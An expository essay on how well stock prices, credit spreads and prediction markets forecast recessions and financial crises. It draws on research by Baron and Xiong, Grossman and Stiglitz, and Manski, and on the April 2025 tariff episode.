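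A few people warned of the danger early. In a note of 26 January, Joseph Norman, Yaneer Bar-Yam and Nassim Taleb argued that ordinary risk estimates fail for a disease that spreads through a closely connected world, and they urged governments to restrict travel at once. They did not discuss share prices. In April the essayist Scott Alexander listed the stock market among the forecasters that had missed the pandemic. He pointed out that a group of forecasters with excellent records had also underestimated it. On 20 February they had given only a 3% chance of more than 200,000 cases within a month, and the count passed that figure. In May Ferguson (2020) compared the pandemic with the war of 1914 in *Black Swans, Dragon Kings and Gray Rhinos*.

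These warnings are easy to remember because they came true. People had also raised alarms about SARS in 2003, swine flu in 2009 and Ebola in 2014, and shareholders who ignored them did well. To judge the critics of February 2020 fairly, we would need a full list of their earlier alarms, just as we need to count a recession signal's false alarms to judge how good it is.

The February record plainly failed as a forecast of the next few months, but the recovery also makes it harder to say which price was wrong. The Federal Reserve and Congress provided enormous support, and by 18 August the S&P 500 was above its February record. Because a share's value depends on many years of profits, a slump followed by a full recovery should reduce it by only a few percent. An investor who had foreseen both the pandemic and the rescue might therefore have paid close to the February price, but would not have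 sold for a third less in March. Unless the news in between was bad enough to justify the drop, either the February price was too high or the March price was too low.

### Bank shares after credit booms

None of these three cases can show a repeated error. Financial crises offer a better test, because many countries have had them and a warning sign is public in advance. *Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson, Shleifer and Sørensen, 2022) covers 42 countries from 1950 to 2016. When lending and asset prices had both grown rapidly for three years, the chance of a crisis in the next three years was about 40%, compared with about 7% in normal times.

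A crisis can be predictable even if investors priced the risk correctly. If shareholders had seen the danger, bank shares would have fallen at once, and people who bought at the lower price would have earned a higher average return as a reward for the risk. Baron and Xiong (2017) tested for this higher return in *Credit Expansion and Neglected Crash Risk*, using data from 20 developed economies from 1920 to 2012. They measured credit booms by the three-year change in bank lending relative to GDP, which investors could have followed in central banks' statistics and banks' annual reports.

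Bank shares were more likely to crash after large credit expansions. Baron and Xiong counted a crash whenever a country's bank shares lost about 30% or more in a single quarter, relative to cash. The chance of at least one crash was 19.3% in an ordinary three-year period, and 5.4 percentage points higher after a credit expansion one standard deviation larger than usual.

Shareholders got no reward for bearing this risk. The table shows average returns on bank shares minus the return on cash. Over the whole sample, bank shares returned 5.9 percentage points a year more than cash.

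| | Next year | Next two years | Next three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the largest credit booms (above the 95th percentile) | −9.4% | −17.9% | −37.3% |
| After the sharpest contractions (below the 5th percentile) | +12.6% | +19.0% | +28.3% |

These returns are logarithmic, so −37.3% means ending up about 31% behind an investor who had held cash. An appetite for risk cannot explain this underperformance. Baron and Xiong avoided hindsight by judging each boom only against the country's earlier history. Before the booms peaked, bank shares had done unusually well, beating cash by 8.5% a year, so their rise was no sign that the banks were safe.

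Very large booms are rare, even in a sample this long. The three-year average rests on 19 separate observations, and the one-year figure is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Baron and Xiong still found significantly negative returns when they grouped the booms into 19 historical episodes, so that a worldwide boom counted once. Returns were also significantly negative between 1950 and 2003, a period that excludes the Great Depression and the 2008 crisis.

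Not every boom ended badly. Bank shares beat cash over the three years after booms in Japan in 1958 and 1962, Britain in 1960 and Switzerland in 1977, but after the British boom of 1972 they fell more than 75% behind cash within two years. Someone who sold bank shares in every boom would have been right on average but would sometimes have looked wrong for years, which is one reason wrong prices can last.

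### Are credit spreads too low before crises?

Lenders also seem to have underpriced the risk of financial crises. Because the United States had only two major financial crises in the past century, Krishnamurthy and Muir (2017), in *How Credit Cycles across a Financial Crisis*, gathered credit spreads from 19 countries over 150 years. Before crises, spreads were about 25% lower than economic conditions would normally justify. If conditions justified a spread of two percentage points, for example, lenders accepted one and a half.

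Spreads and lending usually grow together, but in the five years before a crisis, spreads narrowed as lending sped up. This suggests that lenders were competing to lend rather than responding to borrowers desperate for money. Spreads then jumped as the crisis began, which suggests to Krishnamurthy and Muir that it surprised investors. They kept this account in the version published in 2025.

A forecaster can therefore misread credit spreads. Wide spreads tend to accompany a weakening economy, but narrow spreads are reassuring only if lending is growing at a normal pace. During a credit boom, they are a warning of a financial crisis, though the same signals did not predict ordinary recessions. When Krishnamurthy and Muir used only data available at the time of each forecast, the results pointed the same way but were statistically weaker.

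Muir's 2019 study covers whole stock markets and housing in 17 countries over 140 years. A one-standard-deviation rise in credit growth lowered later excess returns by about two percentage points on shares and by one to one and a half on housing, compared with averages of around 5%. Crashes also became more likely. But average returns after booms were not reliably below zero, so Muir found no "smoking gun" for investor error. Investors who were exceptionally tolerant of risk could have knowingly accepted those returns. The evidence that investors made a mistake is strong for bank shares but only suggestive for the market as a whole.

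Muir thinks investor error is the more promising explanation. Credit booms tended to follow periods when asset prices had been unusually steady. Investors may have taken the recent calm as evidence of safety and borrowed more, and the extra debt then made the next shock more damaging. Standard theories in which people become less averse to risk in good times do not easily fit these facts.

Baron and Xiong conclude that regulators who want early warning of a crisis should watch the growth of bank lending relative to GDP instead of market prices, which respond too late. But lending growth is an imprecise signal. It explained only about 13% of the variation in bank shares' returns over the next three years, and according to Greenwood and colleagues' figures, about three out of five dangerous-looking booms are not followed by a crisis within three years.

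## Do markets change the outcome they seem to forecast?

Regulators, central bankers, company managers and households all watch market prices, and their reactions to a fall can change what happens next. If households spend less because their shares have lost value, and companies cancel projects, they may bring on the slump that the fall seemed to predict. If officials step in and prevent the slump, the fall will look like a false alarm, even though investors had judged the danger correctly.

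### How much less shareholders spend

Share prices often fall shortly before spending does, but investors may have seen the slump coming. To test whether lost wealth itself reduces spending, *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy* (Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek, 2021) compares US counties. Residents of some counties own far more shares, relative to their earnings, than residents of others, so they lose more when the national market falls, although everyone faces the same national outlook. If wealth affects spending, businesses that serve local customers should suffer most in the counties with the most share wealth relative to earnings. The paper estimates each county's share wealth from the dividends that residents reported on their tax returns between 1989 and 2015, with an allowance for retirement accounts.

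For each extra dollar of share wealth, a county's yearly payroll was about 2.2 cents higher seven quarters later. Shops, restaurants and hotels, which depend on local customers, added more jobs than other businesses. Factories, farms and mines, which sell mostly to people elsewhere, added none. If counties with many shareholders simply did better in every boom, their factories should have gained too. These counties also hadn't been growing unusually fast before the market rose.

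Chodorow-Reich and colleagues used these figures and a model of local economies to estimate that households change their yearly spending by about 3.2 cents for each dollar of stock wealth they gain or lose. With different assumptions about wages and local spending, the estimate would be about 4 cents. A study of Swedish households also found about 3 cents. An older study of US households found 5 to 15 cents, while two comparisons of US states found almost no effect.

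In 2015, Americans owned shares worth 2.67 times the country's yearly labor income. For every $100 of labor income, a 20% fall in share prices would therefore mean:

share wealth lost = 0.20 × $267 = $53.40

yearly spending lost = 0.032 × $53.40 = $1.71

Wages and salaries were a little over two-fifths of GDP, so the lost spending comes to about 0.7% of GDP, or roughly 1% of consumer spending. Businesses that lose customers then pay their workers less. Counting these further effects, the study estimated that a 20% fall would reduce the total US payroll by at least 1.7% and hours worked by at least 0.7% after two years, if the Fed did not respond.

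Payrolls usually grow by several percent a year, so a loss of that size would slow the economy but cause a recession only if growth were already weak. The damage might be greater today, because share prices have risen much faster than wages since 2015.

The effect is also slow, starting after one or two quarters and leveling off between the fourth and the eighth. A crash that soon reverses, like the one in 1987, is therefore unlikely to cost many jobs. The delay also makes shareholders' spending a poor explanation for why share prices predict recessions. In Estrella and Mishkin's tests, share prices improved forecasts mainly for the next two quarters, before most of the effect on spending arrives. They added almost nothing a year ahead, when the effect should be close to its strongest, though Fed rate cuts may have hidden some of the effect.

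### How much companies respond

Companies might invest less after a fall in share prices for several reasons. Managers may take the fall as a sign of weak demand, or find it more expensive to raise money by selling shares. They may also fear that a low share price will lead to a takeover or their dismissal. Or the fall may not be the cause, because managers may already know everything that investors know and would have cut investment anyway.

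*The Stock Market and Investment* (Morck, Shleifer and Vishny, 1990) tested whether share returns help to explain investment after allowing for business conditions. It measured those conditions by growth in sales and cash flow for individual companies, and by consumer spending and corporate profits for the whole economy. The table shows how much of the variation in investment growth each set of variables explained.

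| Data | Share returns alone | Business conditions alone | Added by share returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1935–88, without the war years | 33% | 81.3% | 1.8 points |
| US economy from 1952 | 31.0% | 67.4% | 7.3 points |
| Individual companies, 1960–87 | 15.7% | 20.8% | 3.8 points |

Most of the link between share prices and investment therefore disappears after allowing for sales and profits. In the longer national series, a 10% higher share return went with only 0.8% more investment growth, and that estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. If it is right, a 20% fall in share prices would reduce business investment by 1.6%. Business investment is about an eighth of GDP, so the loss would be about 0.2% of GDP. Adding the 0.7% from household spending brings the total to just under 1%.

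The investment figure is rough. In a comment published with the paper, Matthew Shapiro objected that companies set a target for how many machines and buildings they want, and invest to reach it. A regression on the growth of investment leaves out how far each company is from its target, so the size of the estimate is hard to interpret.

The method would also miss a self-fulfilling panic. If managers and households take a crash as a sign of a coming slump and all cut back, they cause the slump, but the drop in investment appears in the regression as an effect of weak consumer spending. Morck and colleagues accepted that their data could not rule this out, but they thought it unlikely, partly because managers had largely ignored both the boom of the late 1920s and the crash of 1987.

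Barro (1989), in *The Stock Market and Investment*, was more favorable to the stock market. Using data going back to 1891, he found that share prices still helped to predict US investment after allowing for profits. But US share prices also predicted Canadian investment better than Canadian share prices did, which he found puzzling. This result would be odd if share prices affected investment mainly by changing what companies pay to raise money at home. It fits better with the idea that US prices contain news about demand in both countries.

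New companies may depend more on the market. Between 1960 and 1987, more companies went public when share prices were high, even after Morck and colleagues allowed for profits and consumer spending. Some of these companies may have waited for a better price, but others might never have raised the money at lower prices.

### When officials act on a forecast

Suppose the Fed wants inflation of 2% and sets interest rates by looking only at private forecasts. Then something happens that will push inflation to 5% unless the Fed raises rates. If forecasters expect the Fed to leave rates alone, they predict 5%. The Fed then raises rates, inflation stays at 2%, and the forecast is wrong. If they instead expect the Fed to raise rates, they predict 2%. The Fed then leaves rates alone, inflation reaches 5%, and that forecast is wrong too.

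In *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy* (1997), Bernanke and Woodford showed that this problem also arises in a full model of the economy. When a central bank strictly targets private forecasts, there is typically no outcome in which people forecast as well as their information allows. Looser rules based on forecasts can instead allow several outcomes, and which one happens depends on what people expect. They concluded that private forecasts may contain useful information but that a central bank needs its own model of the economy.

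In a passage quoted by the economist Woolsey (2011), they call it desirable for private forecasts to stay on target, as long as the central bank doesn't achieve this through a rule that reacts to the forecasts. But when the central bank succeeds, forecasts stay near 2% whatever is threatening to raise inflation, so someone who saw only the forecasts might conclude that there had never been a threat.

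### How an expected rescue hides a weak bank

*Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) studies the same problem in share prices. In a simple version, a bank is either sound or weak. Traders know which, but the bank's regulator doesn't. The regulator can step in, for example by replacing the managers, which would add $20 to the value of a weak bank's shares. Because stepping in is costly, the regulator wants to do it only if the bank is weak.

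| Condition of the bank | Share value if the regulator does nothing | Share value if the regulator helps only weak banks |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | $50 | $50 |
| Weak | $30 | $50 |

If traders expect the regulator to help a weak bank, the shares trade at $50 whether the bank is weak or healthy. The regulator then can't tell from the price whether the bank needs help, so it does nothing, and a weak bank's shares are worth only $30. But if they traded at $30, the regulator would step in and make them worth $50. As with the inflation forecast, no price for the weak bank is consistent with the regulator's response to it.

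Matches like the one at $50 arise naturally in Bond and colleagues' model, where a bank's health can take any value along a scale. Some banks are just weak enough to get help, and the expected help raises their share prices to the level of healthier banks that won't get any.

Better inspections would solve the problem. If inspectors could estimate the value of a bank's shares on their own to within less than $10 either way, they could tell whether the shares were worth $30 or $50. Regulators therefore need good information of their own to make use of market prices. If inspections are less accurate, regulators who watch share prices may step in too often. If inspections are very poor, trading may break down.

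Bond and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Robert DeYoung and others that suggests bond prices reflect the help investors expect from regulators. When examiners gave a weaker bank an unexpectedly poor rating, the price of its bonds rose, presumably because investors expected regulators to make the bank safer.

Bond and Goldstein (2009) argue in *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention* that traders may also have less reason to look for problems if regulators follow prices. A trader who discovers that a bank is weak would normally profit by betting against its shares. But if the bet lowers the price, the regulator may notice and rescue the bank, in which case the trader loses money.

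Bond and colleagues propose a second contract, which pays $1 if the regulator steps in and works as a remedy even if the regulator has no information of its own. When the shares cost $50, a contract price of $1 means the bank is weak, and a price of zero means it is sound.

Interest-rate futures reflect what traders expect the Fed to do, so a forecaster who sees steady share prices should also check these futures. If traders expect large rate cuts, share prices may be steady only because investors expect the Fed to deal with a problem.

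### April 2025

On 2 April 2025, after the stock market closed, President Trump announced tariffs of at least 10% on most imports, with much higher rates for dozens of countries. The S&P 500 fell 12% over the next four trading days. On 9 April, Trump paused most of the higher rates for 90 days, and the index rose 9.5% that day.

The table compares the index with the odds of a US recession in 2025 on Polymarket and Kalshi, two prediction markets. People there trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, so the price gives a rough probability of that event.

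| Date in 2025 | Event | S&P 500 at the close | Odds of a recession in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Trump announces tariffs after the close | 5,671 | 39% |
| 3 April | Shares fall 4.8% | 5,397 | Over 50% |
| 8 April | Shares reach their low for the year | 4,983 | About 66% |
| 9 April | Trump pauses most of the higher tariffs | 5,457 | Briefly under 50% |
| 10 April | Shares lose part of the previous day's gain | 5,268 | 60% |
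| 14 April | Shares recover slightly | 5,406 | 56% |
| 12 May | The US and China agree to cut tariffs | 5,844 | 39% soon afterward |
| 27 June | Shares set their first record since February | 6,173 | 22% at about midyear |

The first jump in Polymarket's recession odds took less than 24 hours, according to *U.S. Recession Odds Surge in Prediction Markets on Tariff Shock* (2025). Benzinga's *Recession Odds Slip Below 40% On Crypto Betting Marketplace* (2025) gives the early-April peak as 66%. Fidelity's *A US Recession In 2025?* (2025) reports that Kalshi's odds were also 66% on about 7 April and had fallen to 56% a week later, still nearly three times their level at the start of the year. The odds fell after the tariff pause but were back at 60% on both exchanges the next day, according to Crowdfund Insider's *After Big Rise in Stock Markets Following Tariff Reversal*.

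The two exchanges defined a recession differently. Kalshi's contract paid out if GDP fell for two quarters in a row, while Polymarket's also paid out if NBER declared a recession by the end of the year. Econbrowser's *"Recession" Odds* (2025) raised the question of whether people trading on both exchanges understood the difference. The difference probably mattered little, because NBER takes about seven months on average to announce that a recession has begun. It would have announced most recessions that started after May too late to meet Polymarket's extra condition.

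GDP had fallen at an annual rate of 0.5% in the first quarter, according to *U.S. Recession Odds on Polymarket Plunge to 22% as Trade Tensions Cool* (2025), so another fall in the second quarter would have been enough for both contracts to pay out. Instead, GDP grew at an annual rate of about 3.8%. Companies had rushed to import goods before the tariffs and then imported much less, which made the first quarter look worse than it was and the second look better. Growth averaged a little over 1.5% across the two quarters, which is slow but not a recession. The economy kept growing in the second half of the year.

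### Was the market wrong, or did officials heed it?

The timing suggests Trump responded to the markets. The pause came a week after the announcement, and that day Trump told reporters that people had been getting nervous and that he had been watching the bond market. Treasury yields had jumped that week, so bond traders may have mattered more than shareholders. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the pause had been Trump's strategy all along. His account isn't decisive either, because administrations don't like to admit that markets forced them to retreat.

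Share prices already depended on what investors expected Trump to do. On 7 April, a false report that he was considering a 90-day pause sent the S&P 500 up by several percent within minutes. Suppose that on 8 April traders put the chance of a pause at 25%, and that the next day's close shows what shares were worth with one. Then:

4,983 = 0.25 × 5,457 + 0.75 × (value with no pause)

With no pause, the S&P 500 would be worth 4,825, or 21% below its February record. On these assumptions, the index stayed out of a bear market only because investors hoped for a pause.

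The same arithmetic applies to the recession odds, which fell from 69% to 54% after the pause, according to Econbrowser's *The Recession Start Predicted (Post-Pause)* (2025). If traders saw a 25% chance of a pause when the odds were 69%, they must have put the chance of a recession without a pause at 74%. Nobody can check that figure, because Trump paused the tariffs.

The 54% chance of recession is easier to judge, because traders set it after the pause and no recession followed. A single miss at those odds is weak evidence that traders were wrong. But Econbrowser calculated that the pause left the average tariff rate about the same, because the 10% tariff stayed in place and the rate on Chinese goods rose. Most of the danger therefore remained, and the lack of a recession suggests that traders had overestimated the damage from tariffs.

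In May, the United States cut its tariffs on Chinese goods from 145% to 30%, and defenders of the market may be right that this was what rescued the economy. But if every later retreat on tariffs counts as a response to the market's warning, no outcome could show that the warning was wrong.

The fall in share prices probably did little damage by itself. The S&P 500 returned to a record high less than three months after its low, before shareholders would have had much time to cut their spending.

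A recession contract that refunded all bets if Trump changed the tariffs would have been better evidence, because its price would have reflected what traders expected if the tariffs stayed. Traders could bet on one possible rescue, an emergency Fed rate cut. Fidelity's *Odds Of 2025 Recession Soar Above 60% On Crypto-Based Polymarket* reported that the odds of such a cut had risen from 20% to 36% in a day before falling back to 28%. Traders therefore took a rescue seriously while shares were falling, though the Fed did not make an emergency cut.

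Researchers could also compare industries, much as Chodorow-Reich and colleagues compared counties. Trump paused many tariffs but kept those on steel and cars. Investors judged the damage well if the companies that still faced tariffs did about as badly as their share prices had implied in early April, and were too pessimistic if those companies did much better.

Fed easing after a fall in shares may have prevented the recessions that some false alarms seemed to forecast. That can't explain 2022, when the Fed kept raising rates while shares fell. It is more plausible for 1966 and 1987, when the Fed eased policy after shares fell. Excluding those two would raise the proportion of bear markets since 1945 that accompanied a recession from 62% to 73%. But this count is generous, because it leaves out failures that have an excuse and keeps every success.

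## Why treat a market price as a consensus estimate?

Many economists treat a market price as the best single estimate available, even though share prices have failed to predict recessions and rate shocks, and officials sometimes change the outcome that a price seems to forecast. They argue that trading combines what different people know into one price, and this argument applies to orange juice as much as to shares.

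### From scattered knowledge to one price

Nobody knows everything relevant, and Hayek (1945) pointed out in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that much useful knowledge never gets into statistics. A shipper knows which vessels are sailing half empty, and a manager knows which machine is standing idle. In Hayek's best-known example, the price of tin rises because a source of supply disappears or somebody finds a new use for the metal, and tens of thousands of users economize on tin without knowing why the price rose.

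Hayek was explaining how an economy coordinates production without a central planner, which is different from forecasting. A manufacturer can respond to a higher tin price without knowing whether a mine closed or demand rose. A forecaster needs to know the cause, just as someone watching share prices fall needs to know whether profits or interest rates are responsible.

Traders can profit when they have better information than the price reflects. Suppose a contract costs 20 cents and pays $1 if a recession begins next year. A trader with good evidence that the chance is 30% expects to make 10 cents on each contract, so they buy. Cochrane and Moskowitz, in *Efficient Markets and Empirical Finance*, describe how competing traders bid a price up like this until it reflects the news. At 30 cents the expected profit is gone, and people who have never seen the evidence can infer the 30% from the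 price.

*Efficient Capital Markets* (Fama, 1970) calls a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" available information. The hypothesis has three versions, which define that information as past prices alone, all public information, or all information, including what insiders know. A market can be efficient even if traders disagree about what the information means, as long as none of them consistently makes better estimates from it than the market price. Fama thought the evidence for the first two versions was strong, but called the full hypothesis extreme and did not expect it to be literally true.

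Pooling many estimates also cancels out individual mistakes. If 100 traders each misjudge an index's future level by about 10 points, and their errors are independent, the average of their estimates will typically be off by only 1 point. But if a misleading report also pushes all of them 3 points in the same direction, the average will be off by about 3.2 points, and adding more traders will hardly help. Traders and Fed officials seem to have shared an error like this in their forecasts of 2022 interest rates.

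### Orange juice and the weather

To test the argument, economists look for something that affects a price but can't be affected by it. In *Orange Juice and Weather*, Roll (1984) chose frozen concentrated orange juice because more than 98% of US production came from the area around Orlando, Florida. A freeze there damages the crop and raises the price of juice.

Roll compared orange juice futures with the National Weather Service's temperature forecasts. Vaughan Williams explains in *Can orange juice help forecast the weather?* that price movements predicted the errors in the official forecasts. If the price closed higher than it opened, a forecaster could improve the official forecast by lowering it. Traders had good reason to study the weather. Juice futures rose 40% when temperatures in central Florida fell into the 20s Fahrenheit on four consecutive nights in 1981. Roll told a newspaper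 that traders had their own meteorologists.

The traders could also see the official forecast, so their success doesn't show that they could have succeeded without it. Matthias Ritter later tested futures whose value depends directly on temperature. According to the abstract reproduced by himaginary (2013), the futures prices generally predicted two monthly temperature indexes better than meteorologists' forecasts did.

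Roll's other main result was that temperature surprises explained only 1% to 4% of the variation in juice returns, even though weather was the most obvious influence on the crop. Critics of efficient markets have often cited this as evidence that prices move for no good reason.

Boudoukh, Richardson and colleagues (2003), in *Do Asset Prices Reflect Fundamentals?*, replied that most temperature surprises shouldn't matter. An unexpected drop from 80 to 50 degrees doesn't harm oranges, but a drop from 30 to 25 can devastate the crop. When temperatures were near freezing, their model explained about half of the variation in returns. Only 4.5% of winter days had freezing temperatures, but those days accounted for two-thirds of the winter's variation. Together with the October days when the Department of Agriculture publishes its first crop forecast, they made up 1.5% of all days and 41% of the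 total variance.

That leaves 59% of the variance for all the other days. Some of it reflects news about the crop in Brazil, but Boudoukh and colleagues did not try to explain all of it. Their result also shows that a simple test can miss a strong link that appears only in certain conditions. This is a problem for anyone testing share prices, because nobody knows those conditions for shares as precisely as the temperature at which oranges freeze.

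### The Challenger accident

The space shuttle Challenger exploded at 11:39 a.m. on 28 January 1986, and investors soon sold shares in its four main contractors. James Surowiecki's book *The Wisdom of Crowds* later made the episode famous, and *Crowds and market caps* (Quiggin, 2005) quotes the passage. *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market* (Maloney and Mulherin, 2003) examines the day's trading in detail.

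| Company | Part in the shuttle program | Share of sales from NASA | Share return that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed | Ground support | 8.5% | −2.1% |
| Martin Marietta | External fuel tank | 11.0% | −3.3% |
| Rockwell International | Shuttle and main engines | 11.9% | −2.5% |
| Morton Thiokol | Booster rockets | 18.2% | −11.9% |

Shares in the first three companies fell by 5% to 9% within half an hour and then recovered part of the loss. So many investors tried to sell Thiokol shares that the New York Stock Exchange halted trading in them 13 minutes after the explosion. They fell further when trading resumed. In June a presidential commission blamed the explosion on seals in Thiokol's booster rockets that had stiffened in the cold. Thiokol's market value had fallen by about $200 million on the day of the explosion, close to Maloney and Mulherin's rough estimate of what the accident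 eventually cost the company, mostly in lost contracts.

*Efficient markets and challenger* (2016) raises the objection that Thiokol may have fallen furthest simply because it depended more on NASA. Maloney and Mulherin had already considered this and estimated that Thiokol's larger NASA sales would justify a fall of about 4.5%, well short of the 12% it actually fell.

But they could not discover how the information reached the market. Thiokol's insiders reported no sales that day. Investors who sold Thiokol shares between the explosion and the halt avoided a combined loss of only about $114,000. Buying shares in the other three companies as they fell and selling at the close would have earned about 0.5%, less than the Dow's gain. These small sums count against the argument that the chance of profit moves the price. Analysts at several brokerages also thought the market had overreacted to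 Thiokol's troubles.

There were also only four suspects, so a random pick would have been right a quarter of the time. Popular books tend to leave out accidents after which the wrong company's shares fell most, so this example may not be representative. Some people at NASA and Thiokol had known about the problem with the seals for at least a year, yet Thiokol's shares had not slid before the launch. The case therefore supports the idea that prices respond quickly to public news, but it counts against the strongest version of the hypothesis, in which prices already reflect what insiders know.

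### Why research has to pay

The efficient-market argument assumes that people gather information because they can profit from it, and also that prices leave no profit to be made. Grossman and Stiglitz, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), showed that these assumptions cannot both be true if information is costly. If prices already reflected all available information, nobody would pay for research. But if nobody did any research, prices would reflect none of that information, and a single well-informed trader could make a large profit.

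In their model, some traders pay a cost c to learn something about a share's future return, while the rest look only at its price. The price rises when informed traders buy, but it also moves with random changes in the supply of shares, so other people can't work out exactly what the informed traders know. More traders pay for the information until it is worth no more to them than reading the price for free. At that point:

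share of the information in the price = 1 − (e²ᵃᶜ − 1) / n

Here *a* measures how much traders dislike risk, and *n* is the variation in returns that the information predicts divided by the variation that nobody can predict. The share is the squared correlation between the price and the information.

Suppose the information predicts half the variation in returns, so n is 1. If a × c is 0.05, the price reveals about 89% of the information. If the cost is four times as high, it reveals about 51%. Once a × c exceeds about 0.35, nobody buys the information, and the price reveals none of it. The amount of noise does not appear in the formula, because more noise makes research more profitable and attracts just enough extra informed traders to offset it.

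Defenders of efficient markets have accepted the point. Fama (1991), in a sequel to *Efficient Capital Markets*, included a condition about information and trading costs in the strong version of the hypothesis. The Reserve Bank of Australia's survey *The Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2000) describes an efficient price as one that reflects at least the information worth the cost of collecting.

A forecaster should therefore expect prices to reflect most of the information that is easy to get and less of the information that is hard to get. Investors' ignorance of the shuttle's seals fits this pattern better than Moench and Stein's finding that bond yields helped to predict share returns, because bond yields are easy to look up. The finding could still fit if investors knowingly wanted different returns at different times.

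### A correct bet can still lose money

Informed traders also need enough money to move the price and enough time for it to correct, as Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued in *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997). Arbitrage here means trading against a wrong price. In practice, a small number of specialists do most of it with other people's money, whereas textbook arbitrage needs no money and carries no risk.

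Suppose a fund buys shares at $80 that it correctly values at $100, and the price then falls to $60. The expected gain from buying has risen from 25% to 67%, but the fund's clients see a 25% loss and can't tell whether its manager was unlucky or wrong. If some of them withdraw their money, the fund has to sell at $60, which may push the price down further. Informed traders can therefore have the least money to invest when prices are most wrong. A manager who fears withdrawals will also buy fewer shares at $80.

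Borrowing adds to the danger. If the fund had borrowed half the purchase price, the fall to $60 would have cost its clients half their money, and its lender might have demanded repayment.

Betting against overpriced shares is even harder. The usual method is to borrow the shares, sell them and buy them back later, and the possible loss is unlimited because the price can keep rising. Bank shares, for example, did unusually well before credit booms peaked, so people who bet against them early would have lost money while they waited.

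Shleifer and Vishny explain how a wrong price can last, but not how to tell which prices are wrong. Their argument also applies less to contracts that expire soon. Someone who buys a recession contract for 20 cents can lose no more than 20 cents and, unlike a shareholder, will be paid on a known date if a recession comes.

### Is the price the average belief?

Even when traders have money to bet, the price need not equal their average belief. The economist Charles Manski showed this in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2006), using a model in which traders don't mind risk, have equal budgets and bet everything.

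Suppose 100 such traders have $1 each, and a recession contract costs 30 cents. Those who put the chance of a recession above 30% buy contracts, and the others pay 70 cents per contract to bet against a recession. If 30 traders buy, their $30 pays for 100 contracts. The other 70 traders' $70 pays for the opposite side of those 100 contracts, so the market balances. The price shows only that 30% of the traders put the chance above 30%. It does not depend on how far above or below 30% each trader's estimate is.

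| Belief of the 30 buyers | Belief of the other 70 | Average belief | Price if traders bet everything | Price if traders are cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5% | 15.5% | 30 cents | 15.5 cents |
| 90% | 25% | 44.5% | 30 cents | 44.5 cents |

In Manski's model, a price of 30 cents is compatible with any average belief between 9% and 51%.

The last column comes from a reply by Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz, *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (2006). They pointed out that sensible people don't stake everything on a small disagreement. If traders care equally about each doubling of their wealth, they bet in proportion to the gap between the price and their own estimate, and the price exactly equals the average estimate. With other plausible attitudes to risk, Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that the price was usually close to the average, but less so when traders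 disagreed widely or the price was near zero or $1.

A market price weights traders' estimates by their wealth, so one rich trader can count for more than a hundred poor ones. This improves the forecast if people who judge well have become rich by trading, but not if the money came from somewhere else.

### From a price to a probability

To get their result, Wolfers and Zitzewitz assume that a dollar is worth the same to traders whether or not the event happens. That assumption is unlikely to hold for a recession, since money is worth more to people in a slump. Traders may therefore pay more for a contract that pays out in a recession than its average payout, much as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back.

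Suppose the chance of a recession is 20%, and a dollar is worth 1.5 times as much to traders in a recession as otherwise. Traders value the contract that pays in a recession in proportion to 0.20 × 1.5, or 0.30, and the opposite contract in proportion to 0.80 × 1, or 0.80. Owning both guarantees $1, so, ignoring interest, their prices must add up to $1:

price of the recession contract = 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.80) = 0.30 / 1.10 = 27 cents

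The 27% is the risk-neutral probability, which is the chance of a recession that the price would imply if traders valued a dollar equally whether or not a recession occurred. A forecaster who reads it as the real chance will overestimate that chance by seven percentage points, even though no trader has made a mistake.

The table repeats the calculation for other chances and for a dollar worth three times as much.

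| Real chance of recession | Price if a dollar is worth 1.5 times as much | Price if a dollar is worth 3 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3 cents | 6 cents |
| 5% | 7 cents | 14 cents |
| 20% | 27 cents | 43 cents |
| 50% | 60 cents | 75 cents |

The distortion is proportionally largest for rare events. When the real chance is 2%, the price is about 1.5 or 3 times what it would be if traders valued every dollar equally. When the chance is 50%, the price is only 1.2 or 1.5 times as high.

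If the forecaster knows how much more a dollar is worth in a recession, the calculation also works in reverse:

real chance = price / (price + 1.5 × (1 − price))

With the 1.5 in this example, the peak odds of 66% in April 2025 would correspond to a real chance of about 56%. But nobody can observe the 1.5, and it depends on who is trading. People whose income is safe in a recession would gladly sell the contract at 27 cents, and if they had enough money, they would push the price toward 20 cents.

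### Why a share index is harder to read

A recession contract depends on whether a recession comes, while a share index also depends on how much a recession would hurt profits, what happens to profits for decades afterward, and what return investors require.

In the earlier example of a share worth 100, a two-year recession followed by a full recovery reduced its value by only 2. If an index behaved the same way, and investors raised the chance of such a recession from 20% to 70%, the index would fall by 1%. The stock market often moves that much in a day for other reasons. By contrast, a recession contract would rise from 20 cents to 70, ignoring any extra payment for risk.

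To infer the probability of a recession from an index level of, for example, 95, a forecaster also has to know what the index would be worth with a recession and without one.

| Index value without a recession | Index value with a recession | Implied chance of recession |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 25% |
| 100 | 60 | 12.5% |
| 97 | 80 | 12% |

Nobody can observe either value, and small changes in the assumptions can halve the answer. Prediction markets give a clearer answer, but they are much smaller. Far more money is at stake in a stock index, which gives investors reason to do much more research.

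### How accurate are Kalshi's economic contracts?

*Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026), a Federal Reserve Board working paper, compared prices on the Kalshi exchange since 2022 with surveys and interest-rate futures. Kalshi sells contracts that pay $1 if the Fed's rate is above a stated level after a particular meeting. For example, in July 2025 the contract for a rate above 4% in December last traded at 40 cents, and the one for a rate above 4.25% at 22 cents. The 18-cent difference implies an 18% chance that the Fed's range would be 4–4.25%. Repeating this calculation for every level gives a probability for each possible decision, whereas futures give only an average.

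On the day before each Fed meeting, the median and the most likely outcome implied by these probabilities both matched the Fed's decision every time. Futures were off by an average of 0.01 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant but came mainly from one meeting, in September 2024, when traders were divided between a quarter-point and a half-point cut. Kalshi's prices implied a higher probability for the half-point cut, which the Fed then made.

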